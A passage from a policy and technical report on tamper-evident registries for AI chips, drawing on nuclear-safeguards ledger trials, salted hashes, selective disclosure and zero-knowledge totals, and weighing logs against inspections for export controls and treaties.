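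The university then worked with STUK, Finland's nuclear regulator, and the Stimson Center, an American think tank, on a version modelled on Finland's national accounts. They launched it in Helsinki in March 2020 and called it SLAFKA, after SAFKA, the Finnish database. Old records mattered especially to Finland because it was building a repository for spent fuel more than 400 metres underground. Inspectors will never be able to check the fuel again there, so for the next hundred years or more the records will be the main evidence of what the repository holds.

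SLAFKA had six fictional participants: two power companies, a repository operator, and a national, a regional and an international regulator. A shipment worked as follows:

1. The sender selects a batch and names the recipient. The ledger marks the batch as in transit.
2. The recipient accepts it and enters its new location, but cannot change the recorded weight.
3. If the recipient measures a different weight, it records a remeasurement as a separate entry.
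4. The ledger marks the batch as unverified until a regulator has inspected it.

Sender and recipient use the same record, so there are no longer two reports to match. A chip registry could copy the last step by marking a chip as unverified whenever it moves, so inspectors could see which entries are based only on what someone reported.

SLAFKA also addressed confidentiality by letting each company see only its own material, while the regulators could see everyone's. The international regulator saw less detail about locations than the other two regulators. However, the developers had not designed the prototype to be secure enough for real data. Other participants had no way to approve an entry, so only the computer that proposed a transaction confirmed that it was valid.

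The SLAFKA prototype also did not test foreign transfers, which are the hardest to match and cause many problems for the IAEA's software, because all its companies were in one country. When a company exported a batch, the ledger made the national regulator the batch's nominal owner and recorded the destination.

The ledger's developers wrote that inspectors would still have to visit facilities and compare the material with the records, and that putting incorrect information on a blockchain does not correct it.

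### Sandia's uranium cylinders

The closest nuclear counterpart to a chip registry is a trial at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, because it tracked individually numbered objects. Uranium travels to and from enrichment plants as uranium hexafluoride, or UF6, in standard steel cylinders. About 100,000 of these exist, and companies move around 15,000 a year, often by sea. According to Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, a missing cylinder can go unnoticed for several weeks.

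In *Prototype Distributed Ledger Technology of UF6 Cylinder Tracking in Ethereum*, Pattengale and Farley (2019) built a private version of the Ethereum blockchain for 11 real facilities with simulated shipments. Each facility would run its own copy. An entry recorded that a facility had shipped or received a cylinder, with the cylinder's number, the coordinates, the time and the country responsible for it.

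According to the report's detailed account, the trial covered 20,000 cylinder numbers and 75,000 shipping and receiving events, or about six months of the world's traffic, although the abstract gives 75,000 as the number of cylinders. The system handled these easily, and Pattengale and Farley concluded that it could cope with the estimated 150,000 events a year. If 20 million chips each changed hands once every four years, a registry would have to record five million sales a year, which is over 30 times as many events but still few for a certificate log.

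At the end of the simulation, the ledger listed only 16,957 of the 20,000 cylinders. The published program added a cylinder to the list only when somebody first reported shipping or receiving it, so the other 3,043 had evidently never moved. About 15 percent of the cylinders were therefore missing, even though no entry was false and nobody had tampered with the record. Nuclear accounts begin with an initial inventory to prevent this gap. A chip registry that recorded only sales would have the same problem, and chips that owners bought before it opened might never appear.

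Pattengale and Farley considered the ledger essentially no different from an ordinary database in what users could do with it. They saw its value in making it harder for a facility to alter shared records to hide a diversion. They also assumed that each cylinder had a reliable number, so their trial does not help with the forged labels in section 5.

They left confidentiality for future work but sketched a solution. A facility would publish its shipping details in encrypted form, with a signed statement that a shipment had taken place. Everyone could then count the cylinders in transit, and the facility could reveal the details later if something went wrong.

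### What became of the trials

No safeguards authority is known to have adopted any of these systems for its official accounts by late 2026. The technology worked well enough in the trials, but states had other concerns. *Evaluating Member State Acceptance of Blockchain for Nuclear Safeguards* (Frazar, Vestergaard and colleagues, 2019) describes a workshop that included 15 participants from nine IAEA member states. Participants became more favourable once they understood how ledgers worked, but some countries still delivered their reports on paper, CDs or USB sticks, and some had laws against sending them electronically.

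There was also a legal difficulty. Frazar (2021), in *Blockchain Applications for Nuclear Safeguards*, notes that a continuously updated ledger might make periodic reports unnecessary, but those reports are the legal basis for inspections. Replacing them could mean renegotiating agreements with well over a hundred states. Frazar found that ledgers generally improved security, efficiency and trust but did not solve any specific problem for the IAEA, which made the cost hard to justify. That seems a fair judgement of the trials.

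Interest has continued at a low level. In *Better Than a Floppy* (2019), Vestergaard argued that blockchain was moving past the hype and gaining legitimacy. In a later article for Nuclear Engineering International, Vestergaard described a successful 2020 test that tracked low-level waste at Sellafield, the largest British nuclear site. The article is not an independent assessment, because Vestergaard was by then a vice president of DataTrails, which had taken part in the test. On January 30, 2025, the IAEA held a meeting in Vienna titled *Exploratory Cooperation on Safeguards Applications of Distributed Ledger Technology*. The word "exploratory" suggests that the agency was still far from using a ledger.

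The shipping industry had a similar experience with a much larger system. Pattengale and Farley suggested linking their ledger to TradeLens, a blockchain run by IBM and the shipping company Maersk, whose members carried more than half the world's ocean container cargo. IBM and Maersk closed TradeLens in early 2023 because they had not achieved the industry-wide cooperation it needed. A chip registry would need cooperation from companies and governments that trust one another even less.

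### Publishing only root hashes

The trials mostly protected secrets by controlling who could read the ledger. Another approach is to keep the entries off the log and register only their hashes. Reilly proposed this for nuclear accounts in an August 2026 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is one person's proposal, and the task force has not adopted it.

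A chip registry could hide its entries to different degrees:

| What the public can see | Who can detect a rewritten entry | Who can detect a false or duplicate entry |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | Anyone who kept an earlier root | Anyone with the right outside information |
| Root hashes only | Anyone who kept an earlier root | The registrar, and inspectors with access to the entries |
| A salted hash of each entry | Anyone who kept the earlier hashes, who can also tell which entry changed | The registrar, and inspectors with access to the entries |
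| Salted hashes, with some entries opened for inspectors | The same | Inspectors, but only among the entries they open |
| A proven total | Nobody, unless there is also a log | Anyone with an independent total, who can detect a gap but not which chips are missing |

None of these options reveals a chip that has no entry, although a total can show that some chips must be missing.

The registrar could publish only a signed root, perhaps once a day, which would extend section 7's proposal for TSMC's records to the whole registry. Witnesses could still check each root against the previous one, because a consistency proof contains only hashes.

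This would suit governments that do not want a shared international database. Reilly notes that a state can run its own log and publish the roots abroad, which lets foreigners check it as well as they could check a shared log. The United States could save the roots of a Chinese log for years without seeing any entries. If the two countries later agreed on inspections, China would have to show entries that matched the saved roots.

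Reilly's design also preserves evidence of disagreements. The sender and recipient of a shipment each register a hidden report with the same random transfer code. An authority with access to both reports compares them and registers the result. If they disagree, or one is missing, the authority must register a discrepancy, which can later be resolved only by adding a correction. If chips were tracked this way, the public could see that a country had, say, 40 unresolved discrepancies in a quarter, but not which companies were involved. An official who wanted to help a smuggler could no longer remove a discrepancy without anyone noticing.

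The public could no longer judge the entries themselves. A company would not learn of a false sale registered in its name unless the registrar alerted it. The proof against rewriting would be as strong as before, but almost nobody could read the entries it protects. The registrar would therefore have to appoint readers, such as inspectors from several governments, to replace the public, and notify every company named in an entry.

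### Why short serial numbers need salt

Publishing the hash of each entry, and not just the root, lets outsiders see exactly which entry has changed. But when there are few possible entries, it also lets them work out what an entry contains. Nobody can calculate the original data from a hash, but an outsider can hash every possible entry and look for a match.

Suppose chip numbers have 12 digits and the registry publishes the SHA-256 hash of each number. There are a trillion possible numbers. A fast gaming processor can calculate roughly 20 billion of these hashes a second, so it could try every number in about 50 seconds and recover the whole list. Hashing each chip's location together with its number would help little. If there were 4,000 possible sites, the search would take just over two days. Someone who already knew a chip's number, perhaps because they had sold the chip, would need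 at most 4,000 guesses to learn where it was.

The remedy is a *salt*, a secret random number that the owner adds to the entry before hashing it:

Published hash = SHA-256(salt, chip number, location)

With a 128-bit salt, an outsider would have to try about 3.4 × 10^38 salts for every guess about the entry. A trillion gaming processors would need about 500 million years to try them all. Reilly calls salting the most consequential requirement in the proposal and insists on a fresh salt for every item. If an owner used one salt for 10,000 chips, an inspector who learned it while checking one chip could guess the entries for all the others.

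A registry needs salts even if it publishes only roots. In section 3, the proof that record 3 was in the log included H4, the hash of the neighbouring record. A buyer who asked for a proof about their own chip would therefore receive the hash of someone else's entry, and without a salt they could guess that entry's contents.

Salts do not hide when entries arrive. If a cloud company adds 20,000 hashes one week after adding almost none for months, observers can infer that it probably received a large delivery. Reilly suggests registering at fixed intervals and adding dummy records when there is nothing to report. This requires few records in Reilly's design, because one registered hash covers a whole report. A company that filed one report a week would need 52 records a year, whether it had 100 chips or 100,000. Reilly warns that the problem can't be eliminated completely.

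### Opening entries for an inspector

Salting also makes it possible to reveal one entry without revealing the rest, which is called selective disclosure. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 chips hashes each entry with its own salt and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. Only the root goes into the registry's log. Later, an inspection could run as follows:

1. The inspectors choose 60 positions in the list at random.
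2. For each position, the owner hands over the entry, its salt and the 14 hashes that connect it to the root.
3. The inspectors recalculate the root and compare it with the one in the log.
4. They ask to see the 60 chips and query them.

If 500 of the listed chips are missing, this gives the same 95 percent chance of detection as in section 6, but the inspectors learn only 60 identifiers. The owner can also hide the exact number of chips by adding dummy entries to bring the total to 16,384. The inspectors then can't tell from the proofs whether the data centre has 9,000 chips or 16,000. But the owner could claim that a position the inspectors chose was a dummy, so it would have to open that position too and show that it was empty.

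Owners must keep their salts, because an entry that nobody can open proves only that something existed. An owner might hide missing chips by claiming to have lost the salts for those chips, so the registrar should treat any entry the owner cannot open as a missing chip.

Selective disclosure makes one fraud much harder to detect. Suppose the data centre has only 9,500 chips but lists 500 of them twice to reach 10,000. Every entry the inspectors open will lead to a genuine chip that is present. They will notice the fraud only if their sample includes both entries for the same chip, and the chance of that in a sample of 60 entries is about 2 percent. Someone who could read the whole list would find the duplicates almost instantly.

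A registry could fix this by having the manufacturer issue each chip a random public code. The chip's number and location would stay hidden, but its code would appear beside every entry about it, so anyone could see if a code occurred twice. If the owner gave the duplicates false codes, inspectors could compare the codes in their sample with the manufacturer's list, and would again have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false code. Reilly uses similar codes for nuclear sites, so that outsiders can check that a series of reports has no gaps without knowing which site it concerns. However, observers could follow each chip's code through every sale and might eventually work out who held the chip.

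### Proving a total without the details

Sometimes a government needs to know only how many chips another country has. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing anything else about the data. Combined with a suitable way of hiding numbers, it can show that a public total matches the sites' figures without revealing any site's figure.

One well-known method is the Pedersen commitment. It hides a number m with a random number r, which plays the role of a salt:

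C = g^m × h^r

Here g and h are fixed public values, chosen so that nobody can change m later without being caught. Multiplying two commitments adds the hidden numbers. Suppose a country has three data centres with 4,000, 2,500 and 3,500 chips. It publishes one commitment for each, then announces the total of 10,000 and the sum of the three random numbers. Anyone can multiply the commitments and check that the result matches the total, but cannot learn how many chips each site has.

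With this alone, the government could easily cheat by adding a fourth site with *minus* 2,000 chips and announcing a total of 8,000. Inspectors who visited the other three sites would still find those sites' numbers correct. The zero-knowledge proof prevents this by showing that each hidden number lies within a permitted range, such as 0 to 100,000.

The proof still does not show that the site figures are true. If a data centre has 3,500 chips but commits to 2,500, the proof will be valid but the total will be 1,000 too low. Inspectors would have to count the chips at some of the sites and ask the owners to open the commitments for those sites. A more elaborate proof could show that a site's figure equals the number of different chips in its salted list, which would also rule out duplicates within that list, but it would take far more computing.

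Two countries might also both claim to have the same chip. Pattengale and Farley mention secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing it to one another. Two governments could use it to check whether any chip identifier appeared on both their lists while keeping the rest of the lists private. This would expose double counting, provided both governments entered their real lists.

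Totals are most useful when compared with production. Governments could discover a gap like the 100,000 undeclared chips in section 7's hypothetical balance from national totals alone. But without the identifiers, they would not know which buyers to question. To find out, inspectors would have to compare the factories' confidential lists with the hidden entries, and they would need permission to read both.

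## What a combined system would detect, and whether the log earns its place

In a combined system, inspectors could read both the factories' lists and the hidden entries, and outside witnesses could check the log without seeing either. Nobody has built such a system for chips, but the parts of the design below come from the nuclear accounts, certificate logs and chip features described in earlier sections.

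### One possible design

Suppose several governments agree on a registrar. It keeps the entries confidential and publishes only salted hashes, and each government runs a witness that countersigns the log's roots. Chip 4711 would then go through five steps:

1. The factory reads the chip's identifier during testing and adds it to a production list. It publishes a new root hash for the list every day and shows the list itself to inspectors in confidence.
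2. The manufacturer signs a transfer that names the buyer and the destination, and the buyer signs a receipt when the chip arrives. If there is no receipt after two weeks, the registrar records a discrepancy.
3. Every three months the owner takes stock, closes a balance like the one in section 4, and signs a list of all its chips. The hash of this list goes into the log. The registrar adds up the owners' balances and compares the total with factory production.
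4. Inspectors arrive at short notice, query a random sample of the listed chips and look for undeclared ones, as in section 6.
5. The inspectors and the owner sign the result, and its hash goes into the log together with a hash of the chips' answers. An owner who disagrees can add an objection, but neither side can withdraw the result.

The order of the steps matters. The owner commits to a list before learning which chips the inspectors will check. The inspectors then commit to a result before learning whether anyone will check their work. Between balances, the owner reports each shipment before it leaves.

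A corrupt inspector could still choose only chips that the owner has ready. To prevent this, the inspector, the owner and a foreign government could each supply a random number, and a program could use all three to pick the sample. Each party would first publish a hash of its number, so that none could change its number after seeing the others. The owner and inspector could then control the sample only if the foreign government helped them.

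### Six ways to cheat

The table compares three systems. "Log alone" means a log with independent witnesses but no inspectors. "Accounts with inspection" means confidential reports, regular balances and random checks of powered-on chips, but no log.

| What happens | Would a log alone detect it? | Would accounts with inspection? | Would both together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official rewrites an old entry | Yes, if someone kept an earlier root | Only if someone outside kept the original report and compares it | Yes, and signed copies can show what the entry was |
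| A holder moves chips after declaring them | No | Probably, if many chips are gone | The same, with a signed declaration as evidence |
| Replicas replace chips | No | Probably, if inspectors query the chips and there are many replicas | The same |
| A factory never enters some of its production | No | Possibly, by comparing production with independent figures | The same, and the factory cannot secretly change its list later |
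| Two states see different registries | Yes, through the witnesses or by comparing roots | Only if the states compare reports or inspect the same site | Yes, without either state revealing its entries |
| An inspector files a false result | No | Only if someone repeats the inspection | The same, but the inspector cannot revise the result first |

The log adds a way to detect cheating in only two of the six cases, the rewritten entry and the conflicting registries. In the other four, somebody has to inspect chips or compare production figures. If a government could afford only one of the two systems, it should choose accounts with inspection.

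Material accountancy and a transparency log can help each other expose false inspection results. Suppose a second team repeats one inspection in ten, chosen at random. An inspector who falsifies a single result has a 10 percent chance of being caught, but one who falsifies 20 has an 88 percent chance. The log fixes each result when it is recorded, so an inspector who hears that a second team is coming can't change the file to say that some chips had failed the test.

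The log might also deter cheating by providing better evidence, even in cases where the table shows no better chance of detection. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, uses a rule from cryptography that cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. As an invented example, suppose inspectors have a 20 percent chance of catching a smuggler, courts convict half of those caught, and the penalty is $100 million. The expected penalty is $10 million. If signed log entries raised the conviction rate to 90 percent, it would be $18 million.

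### Four premises

The argument for combining the two models has four premises:

1. Somebody may be willing and able to rewrite the record.
2. Inspecting chips as they are today cannot reliably show that somebody has done so.
3. A log cannot show that a chip is missing.
4. A log is cheap.

The third premise means that a log cannot replace inspections. The other three are reasons to add one.

The known smuggling cases give little support to the first premise. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the buyer lied about the servers from the start, so nobody had to alter a record afterwards. Lying in the first entry is usually easier than bribing an official later. But smugglers have not yet had a chip registry to alter, and the DigiNotar intruder did alter records that would have revealed the attack.

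A registry could also create new reasons to alter records. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a chain of custody in which the last recorded holder is responsible if a chip is diverted. A company that had lost 500 chips would have a strong motive to add a backdated sale to a shell company. A government that kept its own register under a treaty could change it without bribing anyone. The first premise is therefore fairly strong for a treaty and weaker for export controls.

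The second premise is true of the chips themselves. If an official marks 500 of a data centre's 10,000 chips as scrapped, inspectors will find all 9,500 chips left on the list, as in section 1's example. But inspectors might also have kept the previous list, or ask for proof that the 500 chips were destroyed. In either case, they would rely on a record that the official could not alter. The premise shows that they need such a record, but not that it has to be a cryptographic log.

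The third premise is slightly too strong, because a log can reveal some missing entries. If every owner must file a list every three months, a late list is obvious. The registrar can also compare the owners' lists with the factory's, as in section 7. But both tests depend on honest lists, so an owner who sells chips to a smuggler and keeps listing them on time will pass.

The fourth premise is right about computing costs. Let's Encrypt's certificate logs, which are much larger than a chip log would be, cost about as much each year as four of the servers in the Supermicro case. If governments recorded only one hash for each country's quarterly register, a chip log covering 190 countries would grow by about 24 kilobytes a year.

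The larger difficulty is getting people to use the log properly. In the nuclear ledger trials, the technology was less of an obstacle than states' laws and their reluctance to share data. Governments would also need a procedure for false alarms. A hash mismatch may be evidence of fraud, but it may also result from a software bug or a cosmic ray. The working draft on low-trust verification warns that a cheat could blame a malfunction, and that an agreement could collapse if one side treated every malfunction as a violation. It recommends testing the system to learn which false alarms are typical, and agreeing in advance on how to investigate.

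Most of these burdens exist even if nobody publishes the log's root hash, because any registry needs signing keys, a way to correct mistakes and a procedure for handling discrepancies.

### Would signed copies do the same work?

A simpler system might make the log unnecessary. The seller and buyer of chip 4711 could both sign the transfer, and each could keep a copy and send another to the registrar. If the registrar's official later changed the entry, either company could produce the signed original. Nuclear accountancy works much like this, because the plant, the national authority and the IAEA all keep records.

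For a treaty between two countries, signed copies might well be enough, without a Merkle tree or a witness. Every three months the United States would give China a signed register of its chips, and China would do the same. If China later presented a different version of its March register, the United States could show the one China had signed.

Signed copies work less well in three situations. The first is when everyone who holds a copy wants to change it. A seller, a buyer and a corrupt official could sign a new transfer record in August, date it February, and destroy the old one, and all their copies would agree. With a log, the February roots would not cover the new record, so it could not pass as a February entry.

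A government in a treaty with 50 members might also not want the other 49 to hold a full list of its chips. It could give them a signed hash of the list instead, and they could compare hashes to make sure they had all received the same one. But this is already a simple log with one entry per quarter. The disagreement is then mainly about how often to add entries and how to prove things about them.

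Finally, a signed copy proves only that one document existed. A company can use its copy to show that the registrar has lost or changed the entry for chip 4711, but not that the other entries are intact. A consistency proof covers every entry, including those for chips whose owners have gone out of business or have no interest in complaining.

The log is therefore a useful addition to a registry with thousands of companies and many governments, most of which cannot see one another's entries. It adds much less when two governments exchange complete registers. In both cases, signed transfers should come before the log, because a log of unsigned entries would show when somebody made a statement but might not show who made it.

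### What the proposals ask for

Several of the best-known plans for tracking chips include accounts and inspections but no tamper-evident history. Belfield proposes a chain of custody as part of a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to countries that failed international checks on AI. The chain of custody would start with unique identifiers and a registry, which would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspectors would then carry out random audits. Belfield argues that they would not have to audit every chip or seller, because a large training run needs so many chips that random checks would probably find evidence of diversion. The plan describes the chain of custody as a paper trail and includes no way to detect changes to it.

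*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is much stricter. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and submit a register with locations and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days. A technical body would have to approve each transfer, with at least 14 days' notice, and its inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would count as a working one until the body certified its destruction. This would make it much harder to falsely report 500 chips as scrapped, because the official would also have to forge a certificate.

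The draft treaty calls for tamper-proof cameras in data centres, but its rules for the register do not mention a tamper-evident record. This may not matter much, because the United States and China, initially the only members of the council that oversees the technical body, would both do their own checking. If each kept a signed copy of every register, a later change would be easy to prove.

OHGOOD, the proposed non-profit registry body, would require the buyer to confirm each transfer so that a seller couldn't claim to have passed on chips it still had. Random checks would test the register's accuracy. The plan uses cryptography to protect the chips' identifiers, but not the register's history. The register would be public by default, however, so outsiders could download it and notice later changes. Unless the registrar signed each version, it could dismiss an old download as a forgery.

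*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a "tamper-proof" central database of each chip's serial number, owners, transfers and declared use, and suggests that a blockchain could help track chips across borders. Auditors would also visit facilities, and the paper warns that without credible checks a chain of custody could become "symbolic rather than operational".

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also mentions tamper-evident records, though for checking AI development in general. The board suggests beginning with "cryptographic audit trails and/or self-reporting" because more sophisticated security features in chips would take years to spread. That wording allows for self-reporting alone, so it leaves open whether governments need the cryptography.

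Baker and colleagues instead combine six methods of verification. One uses security features inside chips, two use devices attached to them, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The methods are meant to be largely independent, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to defeat the others.

By this standard, a log and a set of accounts are not independent, because an owner who lies in the first declaration defeats both. Inspections provide a separate check, and so does a technician who reports seeing unregistered chips. Once a government has accounts and inspections, it might therefore gain more from a good whistleblower programme than from a more elaborate log. It could easily have both, since publishing the log's root costs little.

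### A chip's location is not its use

Even if every entry is correct and complete, a registry of owners and locations does not show who is using the chips or why. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 chips in Malaysia and use them over the internet. The chips would be genuine and in their declared racks, so they would pass every check in the combined design.

American export rules now address this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19 requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. To help enforce the rule, a registry would have to record large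 rentals as well as sales. Customers could still hide behind intermediaries, so someone would need to check the customers' real identities.

A treaty on training would require even more information. The simplest option is a register of workloads, in which the operator lists each large job, its size and its purpose. Scher and Thiergart expect that an operator could probably falsify it, for example by splitting one forbidden training run into several harmless-looking jobs. Software can help classify the work. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Meters inside the chips could be more reliable, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread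 enough.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a method that needs no new AI chips. Devices on a data centre's network would record its traffic and send signed hashes of the recordings to the other country, while the owner kept the recordings themselves. The other country would later choose some hashes at random. The owner would put the matching recordings into an isolated computer, which would analyse them and report only what the two sides had agreed to disclose. Guards, cameras and inspections would be needed to stop anyone from rewiring the devices.

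A government that wants to verify how chips are used has a much stronger reason to require a tamper-evident log than one that only wants to know where they are. Inspectors can count chips again next month, but they cannot watch a training run that has already finished. If the owner could change the recordings of that run afterwards, inspectors might have nothing else to compare them with.

Such a system would still depend on knowing where the chips are, because the devices can record traffic only in data centres that somebody has found. For this reason, the draft treaty on superintelligence would have inspectors first find the chips, then monitor their use as a separate task.

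### The burden on lawful owners

Most owners of AI chips are not smugglers, and tracking would take up their time and money. The burden of the draft treaty's 14-day notice for transfers would depend heavily on the owner's size. If 5 percent of a data centre's 10,000 chips failed each year and needed outside repair, about ten a week would have to wait two weeks before leaving, so around 20 chips, or 0.2 percent of the total, would be waiting at any time. But a small company with three eight-chip servers would lose a third of its computing power for at least two extra weeks if one server needed outside repair.

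The simplest way to reduce the burden is to exempt small owners. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s would exempt nearly all individuals, since that many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the amount of training that the treaty prohibits. Owners just above the limit might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. The treaty's commentary says this would not be overly onerous, because cloud customers already work this way. But a hospital or law firm may have bought its own servers to keep its data in the building.

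Incentives for honest reporting can themselves be costly. Under OHGOOD's suggested deposit scheme, a manufacturer might pay 5 percent of a chip's price, and later owners would get that money back over five years if they kept their registrations accurate. The deposit on a $250,000 server would be $12,500, which a large cloud company would hardly notice but a start-up might have to borrow.

Governments could also apply lighter rules to companies they trust. The November export rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but Morrison Foerster notes an exception for users with American headquarters, provided the exporter reports the transaction. This reduces paperwork for many honest companies, but equally honest Malaysian competitors still need licences. Belfield expects similar complaints about a Secure Chips Agreement, because critics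 have long called the Non-Proliferation Treaty unfair for allowing only some countries to have nuclear weapons.

A more serious concern is what a government might do with the information. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power, and they would limit it to activities that use thousands of chips. A registry for export controls could likewise record only each chip's identifier, holder and site, not what the chip is used for. Salted entries would help keep these details from competitors, but the registrar would still see them.

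In return, owners would get a way to defend themselves against wrongful blame. Under a chain of custody, an honest seller could be blamed if a customer's chips turn up in China. A buyer's signed receipt, with its hash in the log, would let the seller prove that the buyer accepted the chips and when.
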